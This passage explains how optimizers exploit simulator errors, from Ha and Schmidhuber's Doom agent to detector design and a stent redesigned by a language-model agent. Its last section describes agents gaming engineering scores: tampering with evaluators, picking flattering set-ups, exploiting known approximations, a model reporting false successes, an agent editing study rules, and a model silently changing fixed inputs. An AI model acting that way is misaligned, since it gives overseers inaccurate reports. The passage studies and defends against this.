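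The two simulators might have disagreed about any ball, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues also ran the deformable simulator on a uniform ball with a stiffness of 10,000 gigapascals, about 15 times that of tungsten carbide. The ball went through the hoop. This shows that the simulators roughly agree for a nearly rigid ball, but it doesn't show how far an ordinary solid plastic ball would stray from the rigid-body prediction.

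Nobody has built the altered ball, and some of its materials may not exist. The optimizer was also set up to cause an error, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues say it is unknown how often such objects arise by accident. The ball still shows why it is hard to define the range of designs for which a simulator has been validated, because any check that uses only the rigid-body simulator's inputs cannot distinguish the two balls.

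### General laws and fitted curves

A simulator built on a general law can often be trusted far from its tests. A pendulum of length $L$ that swings through a small angle takes

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

to go back and forth, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. Suppose someone has checked this formula only for lengths between 0.5 and 1.5 meters. For a 10-meter pendulum it gives 6.3 seconds, which is right. The formula leaves out the size of the swing, and the same laws of motion show how much that matters. A swing of 10 degrees to each side lengthens the period by 0.2 percent, and a swing of 60 degrees by 7 percent. A physicist can therefore work out in advance where the formula will fail.

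A straight line drawn through the measured periods at 0.5 and 1.5 meters is accurate to within 4 percent between those lengths. At 10 meters it gives 11.3 seconds, which is almost 80 percent too long, and nobody could have predicted this error from the quality of the fit.

Most simulators combine physical laws with approximations fitted to data. Airflow programs, for example, conserve mass and momentum, as real air does, but usually model turbulence with fitted constants. This is one reason their predictions agree with one another when an aircraft is cruising but differ more when it is close to stalling.

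### Fireballs that never formed

When the whole simulator is a neural network trained on recorded data, every prediction comes from a kind of fitted curve. The best-known example of an agent exploiting such a simulator comes from David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2018 work on world models, networks that predict what an agent will see after each action. Their agent played a scene from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room throw fireballs. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

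Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained a network to predict the next image in compressed form, then trained an agent entirely inside that network. The agent learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some simulated games. When a fireball started to form, the agent could sometimes make it disappear by moving. It survived an average of 2,086 steps in the learned simulator but 193 in the actual game, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random.

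The network assigned probabilities to several possible next images, and a setting called the temperature controlled how randomly it chose among them. At a higher temperature, the agent could no longer rely on a particular movement to stop the fireballs. The best temperature lowered the average to 918 steps in the learned simulator and raised it to 1,092 in the game. Raising the temperature further made the agent do worse in both. Finding the best temperature required testing in the actual game.

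### Penalizing scores far from the data

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the model to be pessimistic about the designs an optimizer would choose. They study the case in which an engineer has a fixed set of designs with measured scores and can't test more. During training, their program starts from designs in the data and follows the model's own slope uphill for 50 steps. It then lowers the predictions at the designs it reaches and raises them on the data. If $f$ is the model's prediction and $y$ the measured score, training minimizes

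$$\alpha\big(\text{average } f \text{ on reached designs} - \text{average } f \text{ on the data}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average}\,(f-y)^2.$$

To see the effect, suppose the model could set each prediction independently. Let a design make up a share $d$ of the data and a share $m$ of the designs that the uphill search reaches. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f = y - \alpha\left(\frac{m}{d} - 1\right).$$

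The model's prediction for a design drops by $3\alpha$ if the search reaches that design four times as often as it occurs in the data, and rises by $\alpha/2$ if the search reaches it half as often as it occurs there. Where there are no data, $d$ is zero and only the smoothness of the network limits the penalty. The final optimizer also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly in the region where training has lowered the model's predictions. If $\alpha$ is too small, the model still overestimates some designs, and if it is too large, the optimizer never moves beyond the data.

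Trabucco and colleagues prove that for large enough $\alpha$, the average prediction on the designs the optimizer reaches doesn't exceed their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly with the design and that the network behaves like a certain simplified model of neural networks. A sudden failure such as buckling fits the first assumption poorly.

They tested the method on seven tasks, including robot bodies, proteins and superconductors. On one of the robot tasks, following an ordinary model's gradient produced bodies that scored 0.29, while the best body in the data scored 0.57. Only the conservative model beat the best example in the data on every task, though the ordinary model did slightly better than it on a task involving short DNA sequences. For three of the seven tasks, the "true" score came from another fitted model, so those results compare one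 learned model with another.

These experiments are old, but *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) still names the problem as the key difficulty of the field and lists conservative training among many current remedies. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) mentions another remedy, from Tan and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that models should learn to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. A model trained this way can still err by ranking a useless design first.

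Other researchers restrict the optimizer instead of changing the model. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) measures how far each candidate wing is from its 20 nearest neighbors in the training data and rules out wings beyond a fixed distance. This keeps the search away from regions without training data, but how well it works depends on which features the distance includes. For example, if the distance includes only shape and the ten rigid-body numbers, the altered basketball is practically zero distance from the ordinary one.

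A learned model can also extrapolate well if it is retrained on the original simulator's results for the designs the optimizer finds. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to imitate Finesse, a physics simulator for these very large optical instruments. The first training set was a million random designs, fewer than 5 percent of which met the limits on laser power. An optimizer searched the network for better designs, Finesse recomputed them, and the network was retrained on the corrected values. After five such rounds on the largest layout, the best design could detect signals about 200 times weaker than those detectable by the best design from five days of optimizing directly in Finesse. Even the first round produced designs far better than any in the training data. On the smallest layout, optimizing directly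 in Finesse did better by a factor of about five.

The method works because every design that exploits an error in the network becomes a training example, with Finesse's result used as the correct answer. The training data therefore includes any errors in Finesse's results.

### When the model chooses its own test

An engineer might use error bars to decide how far to trust a prediction, but the usual way to calculate them assumes that the new design comes from the same source as the old ones. Suppose a model predicts how brightly proteins glow, and the engineer has measured 99 proteins that weren't in its training data. The engineer sorts the model's errors on these proteins from smallest to largest. If the next protein comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all the errors, so it has a 90 percent chance of being no larger than the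 90th error on the list. This method is called conformal prediction, and it works for any model, including an inaccurate one.

A designed protein doesn't come from the same source as the training data, because the engineer chose it for its high predicted performance. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The training data shape the model, the model determines which designs come next, and only the relation between a design and its real performance stays fixed.

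In the earlier example of a million designs, where real differences and errors were equally large, the winner's score was too high by an average of 3.44 standard deviations of the error. An ordinary 90 percent interval extends only 1.64 standard deviations on each side of the score, so it would contain the winner's real performance less than 1 percent of the time.

The correction gives each measured protein $x$ a weight,

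$$v(x) = \frac{\text{probability that the design procedure produces } x}{\text{probability that the original sampling produces } x},$$

so that errors on proteins like the designed ones count for more. The designed protein gets a weight too, and since nobody knows its error yet, the calculation has to allow for an arbitrarily large one. Suppose the 99 measured proteins have an average weight of 1. If the designed protein's weight is above 11, it makes up more than a tenth of the total, and a 90 percent interval then has to be infinitely wide. With 10,000 measured proteins, the weight could rise to about 1,100 before this happened.

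If data are scarce, the engineer must use the same proteins to train and test the model, and the weights then depend on the measurements. The engineer leaves out each measured protein in turn, adds the designed protein with a guessed brightness, retrains the model and recalculates the weight. The interval contains every guess consistent with the weighted errors. For simple models, a mathematical shortcut avoids retraining for every guess.

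Fannjiang and colleagues tested this on 8,192 fluorescent proteins that other researchers had already measured. They trained a model on 96 to 384 of them, used it to choose a new one, and repeated this 2,000 times for each setting. For blue fluorescence, the 90 percent intervals contained the measured value about 90 to 92 percent of the time. But when the model had little training data and the search strongly favored high predictions, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness, which made them correct but useless. In a second test, on proteins that form the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, more than 17 percent of the designs from the most aggressive search had infinitely wide intervals.

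The intervals can also show when to stop optimizing, even while the predictions keep improving. For red fluorescence, stronger selection kept raising the average prediction. Beyond a moderate strength, however, designs became less likely to have an interval entirely above the brightness of a natural parent protein.

The guarantee has demanding assumptions:

- The original designs must be independent random draws from a known distribution, or one that the engineer can estimate. Laboratories that mutate proteins at random can often meet this condition. A file of brackets that people have drawn over 20 years can't.
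- The original sampling must have had some chance of producing any design that the optimizer might choose. This rules out a new kind of design that it could never have produced.
- The optimizer must choose at random with known probabilities. If it always picks the single highest score among endless possibilities, the weight has no finite value.
- The 90 percent is an average over many repetitions of the whole process, including the collection of new training data. It isn't a promise about one particular protein.

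The measurements must also come from the real world. If they come from a simulator, as they do for many surrogates, the intervals describe how far the surrogate is from the simulator, not from reality. AlphaFold's confidence in a designed protein binder has the same limit, because that confidence is itself a prediction.

### Fifty gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, which first detected gravitational waves in 2015, splits laser light between two arms, each 4 kilometers long. A passing wave stretches one arm and shortens the other very slightly, and the difference is detectable when the light recombines. All of today's large detectors use a similar layout. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for different layouts in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025.

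They described a detector as a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers. A fully transparent mirror effectively disappears, so a gradient method could change the layout by adjusting continuous values. Finesse calculated how strongly each design would respond to a wave and how much noise would reach the output, including quantum fluctuations of the light and variations in the laser's power and frequency. Penalties kept the light from overloading the mirrors and detectors.

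After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search found 50 designs better than LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector whose settings Krenn and colleagues had also optimized. The largest reported gain was for the waves that follow a collision of two neutron stars, for which the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could therefore detect collisions 4.1 times as far away, in a volume of space about 69 times as large.

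The optimizer exploited approximations. Finesse evaluated each design at 100 frequencies. When it used fewer, the search produced detectors with very narrow resonances exactly at those frequencies, much as Drela's airfoil developed a bump for each lift coefficient.

The optimizer also moved toward designs where physics missing from the score mattered. Some bounced light between 10-gram mirrors a short distance apart. When Krenn and colleagues simplified the best designs, they calculated that thermal noise from the mirrors' coatings was "unacceptably high". Longer gaps allow a wider beam, which averages out more of this noise, so they raised the minimum gap from 10 centimeters to 5 meters and optimized again. The simplified design for neutron stars is half as sensitive as the original, which would cut the gain in volume from about 69-fold to about 9-fold.

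The score also leaves out other effects. Krenn and colleagues mention distortions of the beam and mirrors, and whether such a detector could be kept under control. *Generative Optical Design*, a Caltech Experimental Gravity web page from Adhikari's group, adds thermal noise in the mirrors' suspensions, changes in local gravity, alignment-system noise, and instabilities in which light and vibrating mirrors amplify each other. It says that including such effects may change which layouts are best. These omissions could matter more for the new designs than for LIGO. In the supernova design, light pressure on 10-gram mirrors amplifies the signal a thousandfold, so the design's advantage depends on how those mirrors really behave.

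Krenn and colleagues checked that small random errors in the parts wouldn't ruin the designs if operators could readjust the lasers. They also say that most of the designs need neither new kilometer-long vacuum tubes nor extreme changes to LIGO's sites. A full test would still mean taking one of the world's few large detectors out of use and rebuilding it, with no assurance that the new layout would work. Software is much easier to check. According to its developers, quoted in Physics World, a new controller for LIGO's mirrors worked as well in repeated tests on the Louisiana detector as it had in simulation.

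Newer simulators speed up the search but don't settle whether their predictions hold for unfamiliar designs. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn present a simulator that supplies exact gradients. *ADAPT for Science* (2026) describes a recent search that also uses such a simulator and scores designs on quantum noise and the laser's two kinds of noise at 100 frequencies, but not on thermal noise. A design that did well in both searches would have passed nearly the same test twice. It would be more useful to build the unusual parts on a small scale, such as a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors, and compare their noise with the prediction.

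### Optics experiments that looked impossible

Krenn had earlier written Melvin, a program that designed experiments physicists could build, while in Anton Zeilinger's group in Vienna in the 2010s. Melvin combined standard laboratory parts and calculated the quantum state of the photons that would come out. The aim was to produce unusual kinds of entanglement, in which measurements on several photons are linked. One of Melvin's solutions seemed impossible, and Krenn at first suspected a bug.

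The solution used crystals that occasionally turn one photon into two. Melvin had arranged them so that the photons' paths overlapped and nobody could tell which crystal had produced them. That uncertainty was enough to entangle the photons. Dharna and colleagues cite this work as an example of a computer's proposal that people dismissed as impossible but experiments later confirmed. In 2018 the Vienna group also used an idea from Melvin to entangle three photons with three possible states each, instead of the usual two.

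Melvin's designs and the detectors were about equally strange, but in different ways. Melvin put familiar parts in an unfamiliar order, and each part behaved as it does in any optics laboratory, so the calculation was likely to be right, and a team could check it with a tabletop experiment. The detectors also rearrange familiar parts, but some of them need mirrors with very little mass under intense light, and the score omits effects that may be large in those conditions.

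A design's strangeness is a poor guide to whether its score is wrong. The bent wire that NASA flew in 2006 looked stranger than the helical antenna it replaced, but it worked. The altered basketball looks like any other ball. An engineer who rejected every unfamiliar design would limit the search to what people already build, and would have discarded Melvin's best result as a bug. Novelty is a reason to find out which physical effects a design depends on and to test those before building the rest.

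## What makes a simulator harder to exploit?

An exploit usually relies on an error that repeats. Sims's jumping creatures could evolve to use a flaw in the collision code because the same movement triggered it in every trial. Engineers can weaken such exploits by varying the simulator from trial to trial. They can also test some designs physically or in a better simulator during the search, or check the final designs with a separate test that the search never used.

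### Noise in the 1990s

Controllers that evolved in early robot simulators often failed on real robots. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random noise to the simulator would help. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors, and fitted it to measurements of the robot's sensors and motors. They then evolved small neural networks with no noise, with the amount of noise they had measured on the robot, and with twice that amount. At each noise level, five runs produced controllers that avoided obstacles, and five produced controllers that steered toward a lamp. They loaded the controllers onto the robot and scored them out of 10 for how closely their real behavior matched their simulated behavior.

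| Noise in the simulator | Average mark, avoiding obstacles | Average mark, seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average covers only five controllers, but individual failures show how the wrong amount of noise causes problems. In simulation without noise, one controller circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. It was blind on one side, which didn't matter as long as every turn was exact. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it left its circuit and hit things.

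Too much noise allowed a different exploit. One light-seeking robot had a sensor on each side, each driving the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received slightly too little light to produce a signal. In the simulator with doubled noise, random fluctuations sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were steadier, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall behind it.

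Suppose the two sensors each read 9 on average, the threshold is 10, and the real noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Both readings exceed the threshold about once in 26,000 moments. If the noise is twice as large, this happens about once in 90. The extra noise is itself a simulation error, and this controller depended on it to move.

### Minimal simulations

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, argued that a simulator has to be accurate only about the effects a controller relies on. The engineer first chooses a "base set" of interactions sufficient for the task, such as how the infrared sensors respond to a nearby wall, and models them with some care. The simulator also needs other values and processes to run, which Jakobi called "implementation aspects", and these may have no basis in reality.

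The engineer varies the implementation aspects at random from trial to trial. A controller that relies on any of them does well in some trials and badly in others, so only controllers that rely on the base set alone score well consistently. The engineer also varies the base set slightly, because no model of it is exact. Jakobi hypothesized that if engineers follow these rules, it doesn't matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulator is. In two tests, controllers developed in very simple simulators worked robustly on real robots. One performed a memory task on a Khepera, and the other steered a robot hanging from a gantry toward a triangle instead of a square.

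The method saves a lot of modeling work, but the engineer has to know which parts of the simulator to trust. For example, an engineer who doesn't know about buckling would put the bracket program's stress calculation in the base set.

### Domain randomization

The modern version is domain randomization, which varies parameters such as mass, friction and time delays between training runs while the optimizer maximizes the average score. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), newer methods differ from the early work mainly because they change the simulator's parameters directly.

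Suppose an exploit adds 20 points to a controller's score, but only if friction is within 1 percent of its standard value. If friction varies evenly by up to 20 percent in either direction, the exploit works in one run out of 20 and adds only one point on average. A controller that gains two points in every run without the exploit will score higher on average. The higher temperature in Ha and Schmidhuber's learned Doom simulator had a similar effect.

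Domain randomization has produced impressive results, though the best-known ones are old. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) cites a robot hand with 24 degrees of freedom that learned to turn objects in its fingers. It also cites a 2019 follow-up in which the randomization ranges widened as the controller improved, and the hand manipulated a Rubik's Cube. In a 2018 experiment it cites, randomization alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to improve their model of the robot's motors, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

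The motor model was a problem because randomization changes only the numbers in the equations. Varying the steel's strength and the rib's thickness would not reveal that a bracket buckles, since the program leaves out buckling at every setting.

Training over a wide range of simulated conditions can make a robot more cautious. A robot trained to walk on any surface from ice to rubber will probably take shorter steps than one trained for the floor it will actually use. If the engineer narrows the range to avoid this, the real conditions may fall outside it. Some methods use real data to choose the range. SimOpt, for example, adjusts it until simulated movements match recorded ones.

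### Measuring the bias

Training on many random simulators can still produce a controller that fits those particular simulators too closely. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate the simulation optimization bias. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the score of controller $\theta$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. If the optimizer trains on $n$ randomly drawn simulators, the bias is

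$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,\xi_i)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The second term is the best average score any single controller could achieve over the whole range of simulators. On average, that controller would get the same score on the $n$ training simulators, and the optimizer always finds a controller that scores at least as well on them, so the bias can't be negative. This is the optimizer's curse again, with the random choice of simulators as the source of error.

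Suppose a controller has one setting $\theta$, each simulator has its own ideal setting $\xi$, and the score is $-(\theta-\xi)^2$. The ideal settings are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the best controller overall is $\theta=0$, with an average score of −1. An optimizer that trains on five simulators picks the average of their ideal settings. That setting scores −0.8 on average on those five simulators and −1.2 on new ones. Half of the 0.4 gap is the bias, and the other half is a real loss from choosing the wrong setting. With 50 training simulators, the scores are −0.98 and −1.02.

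Computing the bias exactly for a real robot would take infinitely many simulators, so Muratore and colleagues draw new ones, train reference controllers on them, and measure how much better those controllers do there than the candidate. On average this overstates the candidate's real loss, which is safer than understating it. If the difference is too large, their program trains again on more simulators. Controllers trained this way balanced a ball on a plate and a pendulum on a cart, both on real machines and without further training. However, every check requires training additional controllers.

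However, the fresh simulators come from the same family as the old ones. If no simulator in that family models the slack in a gear, a controller can have almost no measured bias and still fail on the robot.

### Real tests during the search

Tests on a real robot can reveal errors that all the simulators share. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) describe the transferability approach, which uses a few such tests to learn where the simulator is accurate:

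1. The engineer runs a few controllers on the robot and records how far their real behavior differs from the simulation.
2. A regression model learns to predict this difference from features of the simulated behavior, such as how often the feet touch the ground.
3. The optimizer searches for controllers that have both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference, and keeps those that no other controller beats on both.
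4. From time to time, the engineer tests one of the new controllers on the robot and updates the regression model.

Suppose a hopping gait reaches 50 centimeters per second in simulation but has a large predicted difference from reality, while a shuffling gait reaches 20 with a small one. The optimizer keeps both and searches for a compromise, perhaps a walk at 35 centimeters per second that the simulator predicts well. Conservative objective models also steer a search away from unreliable predictions, but they work from a fixed set of data. Mixing real and simulated trials, as in the tests of robot arms, corrects the score of a finished controller but doesn't guide the search.

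The method may discard good designs. A running gait that works on the robot but is hard to simulate would get a poor transferability score. The regression model also can't learn to avoid an error that none of its features reflect.

### The accept-or-shrink rule

When a real test is too expensive, a slow, accurate simulator can check a fast, approximate one. *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, by Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998), gives a rule for doing this. The trust region is the area around the current design where the optimizer may use the fast model.

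Let $f$ be the accurate simulator's result and $a$ the fast model's, both for a quantity such as drag that should be small. At the current design $x$, each round goes as follows:

1. The engineer adjusts the fast model so that its value and slope at $x$ match those of the accurate simulator.
2. The optimizer uses the fast model to find the best change $s$ whose length is no more than the radius $\Delta$.
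3. The accurate simulator evaluates the new design, which gives the ratio of actual to predicted improvement,

$$r = \frac{f(x)-f(x+s)}{f(x)-a(x+s)}.$$

4. If the accurate simulator shows any improvement, the optimizer accepts the new design. Otherwise it returns to $x$.
5. If $r$ is below about 0.10, the radius shrinks. If $r$ is above about 0.75, it grows, up to a fixed limit. In between, the next radius is the length of the step just tried.

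Suppose a wing has a drag coefficient of 0.0300 and the fast model predicts that a change will lower it to 0.0290. The accurate simulator gives 0.0292, so $r$ is 0.8. The optimizer accepts the new wing and may take a longer step next time. If it does, and the fast model predicts 0.0272 but the accurate simulator gives 0.0295, $r$ is −0.15. The optimizer then rejects the latest wing, shrinks the region and tries again from the one it accepted. If a design turns out better than predicted, the rule doesn't shrink the region, since only overestimates of the improvement can mislead the search.

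Alexandrov and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, a search with checks against the accurate simulator converges to a design that no small change would noticeably improve, as measured by that simulator. Without these checks, convergence to such a design isn't guaranteed. As Alexandrov notes in *On Managing the Use of Surrogates in General Nonlinear Optimization and MDO*, an improvement on a model that takes less compute may not be an improvement on the more accurate one.

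Each round requires at least one slow simulation, plus the slope, and the search may settle on a local optimum far from the best design. The accurate simulator's results determine which steps the search accepts, so it is not a held-out judge, and the optimizer can exploit its errors too.

### Disagreement between simulators

Another remedy is to score each design with several simulators and use the lowest score, or to subtract points when the scores differ. If two simulators each have a bug that affects one design in 100,000, and the bugs are unrelated, only one design in 10 billion is affected by both. A random sample of a million designs would almost certainly contain none.

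This fails when the simulators share an assumption. Suppose each simulator's error is the sum of a shared part with variance $c^2$ and an independent part with variance $e^2$. The average score of $m$ simulators then has an error variance of

$$c^2 + \frac{e^2}{m}.$$

If the simulators' shared error has variance $c^2 = 0.5$ and their independent errors each have variance $e^2 = 0.5$, averaging ten simulators reduces the total variance from 1 to 0.55, but averaging a thousand can't bring it below 0.5. Disagreement between simulators reflects only the independent errors. Two bracket programs that both leave out buckling will give similar results for a thin rib that is far too weak, and a penalty for disagreement may favor such ribs. The airflow programs at the drag workshops likewise shared an error in the lift near the rear of the wing.

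A second simulator is most useful if it includes different physics, not just different code. Each added simulator requires more computation, and if designs are judged by their lowest score, one overly pessimistic simulator can rule out a good design.

### A stent redesigned by GPT-6 Astra

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, a November 2026 study by Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, combined several precautions. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent, a tube of zigzag rings that holds a blood vessel open. Doctors crimp a stent onto a balloon, guide it to the narrow part of the vessel and inflate the balloon. The metal strains most at the bends of the zigzags, called crowns, and this stent has 60 of them.

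The agent could change about 1,650 values in the stent's computer drawing and had a budget of 15 simulations, including one of the original design. A separate program built, meshed and simulated each proposal in about two hours. The score was the 90th percentile of the crown strains, so lower was better. The new stent also had to be as wide inside as the original after expansion and shorten no more than the original did, with small tolerances on both. It could not use more metal.

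The agent reduced the score by 32 percent, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, for \$19 in language-model fees. Its first three proposals, based only on the original design's results, produced three quarters of this improvement.

Each design got a new mesh, which could change its score slightly. To measure this noise, Starostina and colleagues rebuilt four designs with struts a thousandth of a millimeter thinner, which should have lowered the scores by about 0.0002. Instead, all four scores got worse, rising by 0.0008 to 0.0031. The researchers attribute this to the optimizer's curse, since each design had been the best of its search and had probably been lucky with its mesh. But if increases and decreases were equally likely, all four scores would rise one time in 16. The researchers counted two designs as different only if their scores differed by more than 0.004. The 32 percent gain is about 13 times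 that threshold, and a rebuild of the winner scored 0.1088.

### Loopholes closed in advance

The 0.004 threshold was one of four rules meant to close loopholes. The others were:

- **Fixed goals.** The researchers set the score, the limits and their tolerances before the agent's first call. If they chose a looser tolerance after seeing results, they had to report it separately.
- **No credit for failures.** A design that couldn't be built, meshed or simulated used up one simulation and never counted as valid.
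- **Absolute limits.** The original stent is 38.7 mm long and shortens by 1.33 mm, or 3.43 percent. A 41 mm stent that shortened by 1.40 mm would do slightly better in percentage terms without any real improvement. In early tests, two of three answers from the model did lengthen the stent.

The researchers used a percentile because the maximum strain depends heavily on the mesh and on three fixed points that keep the simulated stent from sliding. These points put extra load on nearby crowns, which doesn't happen in a real stent. In one test, the researchers gave the model only the numbers, with no mention of physics in the prompt. The model moved a link away from one of the affected crowns. This avoided an artifact of the simulation but didn't improve the score, and it made the stent shorten 66 percent more.

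People also wrote the simulation setup. When the researchers let language models write it for a simpler part, in three sessions the weakest model produced simulations that measured the wrong thing, such as a bar under no load, and reported success.

In a side experiment with a simpler part, a plate with a hole, the industrial optimizer Tosca reduced the peak stress at the hole to 95.5 megapascals on its own coarse mesh, but a finer mesh gave 109.4 for the same shape. Tosca had created a sharp step that the coarse mesh couldn't resolve. Language-model agents working on the same coarse mesh gained 4 to 10 percent from its errors, compared with Tosca's 13. The agents knew that a finer mesh would decide the final result, and their drawing tools allowed only smooth bumps.

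### The held-out judge

The two-hour simulation leaves out crimping and damage. For a stricter test, the team used an independent model of the full deployment, which takes 17 to 39 hours per run. The agent had never received feedback from it. They tested one design from earlier sessions, when they were still developing the system. That design was about 25 percent better than the original on the two-hour model.

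| Result in the full-deployment model | Agent's design compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Crown strain, 90th percentile | 14% lower |
| Strain in the most strained crown | 24% lower |
| Diameter at which the most damaged spot begins to fail | 16.1 mm instead of 15.2 mm |
| Porosity (tiny holes) at that spot, fully expanded | 1.2% instead of 3.4% |
| Share of the metal past the point where failure begins | 8.6% instead of 7.0% (worse) |
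| Force needed to crimp the stent | About 16% higher (worse) |

Crown tips that faced each other also touched when the stent was fully crimped. These drawbacks could arise even if the two-hour model calculated everything correctly. Its score covered only the most strained crowns, so the agent could spread strain into more of the metal, and the score didn't penalize a stent for being harder to crimp.

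The two models measure different quantities, so the drop from 25 to 14 percent may not all be due to exploitation. The two-hour model expands the stent from 16 mm to about 23 mm. The full model first crimps it to about 10 mm before expanding it, so the diameter changes by about 19 mm instead of 7. After crimping alone, the agent's design was only about 12 percent less strained than the original. As a rough illustration, suppose strain were proportional to the change in diameter, and the agent's design reduced it by 25 percent over the 7 mm that both models cover and by 12 percent over the other 12 mm. The overall reduction would then be about 17 percent even if the two-hour model made no errors.

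The two-hour model also uses a different magnesium alloy from the full model, with data from a single tensile test, and treats tension and compression alike. The full model uses the alloy ZX10 and accounts for damage and for bending that reverses direction. Some of the shortfall may still come from exploiting the simulator's errors, but a single comparison of one design can't show how much.

To find out why the gain shrank, the researchers could change one factor at a time, for example by running the two-hour model with ZX10's properties. They could also run several designs that the agent had not optimized through both models. If the gain shrank just as much for those designs, the cause would be the different alloy and loading. If it shrank more for the optimized designs, that would point to exploitation.

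The full-deployment model is itself a simulator, and Starostina and colleagues report no test of a physical stent. They also haven't run the 32 percent design through the full-deployment model. If they ran ten designs through that model and built the one with the best result, the model would no longer be a held-out judge, and the optimizer's curse would apply to its results too.

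## Can a simulator judge an AI that understands how simulators fail?

The evolutionary algorithm that bred Sims's creatures had no information about time steps and found the flaw because random mutations happened to produce fast twitching. A language-model agent can know about a simulator's flaws from the start, because its training data or workspace may include solver manuals and papers on known errors such as checkerboards. Suppose one bracket in 100,000 has a rib so thin that it would buckle, and the simulator doesn't model buckling. An agent that tries 40 brackets at random has a 0.04 percent chance of finding such a bracket. An agent that has read about the omission in the manual can draw one on its first attempt, or use the same knowledge to avoid thin ribs.

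An agent can get a false score by tampering with the scoring program, by choosing a simulation set-up that makes its design look better than it is, or by submitting a design that exploits a known approximation in the simulator. Developers can largely prevent the first two by isolating the evaluator, so that the agent submits only a design and a separate program sets up, runs and scores the simulation. The agent can still exploit the approximation, because isolation doesn't change the simulator's physics.

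### Tampering with the score

PhysDesignBench, the set of 26 engineering tasks by Momeni and colleagues, is thoroughly protected against tampering. An agent typically gets two hours and 30 or 40 probes, which are trial evaluations that return feedback. A separate service counts the probes. Only the final design leaves the agent's container, and the final grading ignores the probe results and any plots or scores the agent produced. When Momeni and colleagues submitted forged measurements and deliberately invalid designs, the evaluator rejected them.

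*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47 tasks from battery charging to truss design, takes similar precautions. Agents can't modify the scoring programs, and the benchmark reads each score from the evaluator's own output instead of from a file the agent writes.

Momeni and colleagues also created two versions of their tasks that openly encouraged agents to attack the evaluator. In the runs that finished, the agents declined or stopped without trying. The researchers say these tests are too limited to show that the evaluator would withstand a determined attack.

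An agent can also change the rules by mistake. In a small side study by Starostina and colleagues, a language model had to reshape one bend of a stent, and a second copy of the model reviewed the study's rules. In one session with the open model Qwen 3.5, the reviewer wrongly objected to an exact formula for the volume of metal. The agent accepted the objection, edited the rules and left the official study. Write-protecting the rules would have prevented the edit, whatever the agent's reason.

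### When the agent writes the set-up

A simulation set-up includes the loads, supports, material and mesh. If an agent fixes the whole back of the wall bracket in place instead of only the bolt holes, the bracket may look stronger. This involves no tampering, and the solver will correctly compute the strength of a bracket glued to the wall.

Starostina and colleagues tested whether language models could write a set-up from a plain description. The task was to choose the widths of a metal bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled, without using more metal or resisting with less force. The researchers knew that the best answer was a uniform bar. Five models produced a correct set-up in ten of 11 sessions, and nine of those ten found the best bar. Qwen 3.5 succeeded in one of nine sessions. In five others, it never got the first design to run. The remaining three were the false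 successes mentioned earlier: a bar under no load, a bar that could not deform permanently, and a bar that showed no strain at all.

These failures look like incompetence, since the same model usually couldn't produce a working simulation. But a maker who read only the final report couldn't tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. The maker also wouldn't know the right answer for a new part in advance.

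The wrong inputs can defeat even a perfect solver. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) gives an example about the chirp mass of two orbiting bodies, a combination of their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ that governs how their gravitational-wave signal rises in pitch:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{(m_1 m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}}.$$

Suppose a user asks for a pair with a chirp mass of 50 suns and a total mass of exactly 100. No such pair exists, because for a given total the chirp mass is largest when the two masses are equal, and two masses of 50 give only 43.5. The language model should refuse. But if the checker accepts whatever masses the model supplies, the model can raise the total to 115 without telling the user and receive a certificate. The formula and arithmetic are correct, but the pair doesn't have the total mass the user asked for. To prevent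 this, the checker must take the fixed quantities from the user's request.

Having people write the set-up, as they did for the stent, adds work for every new part. It also isn't a complete defense if the set-up depends on the design. Cheney's team wrote the rule that set the time step for their soft robots, but evolution still exploited that rule by producing robots with few cells.

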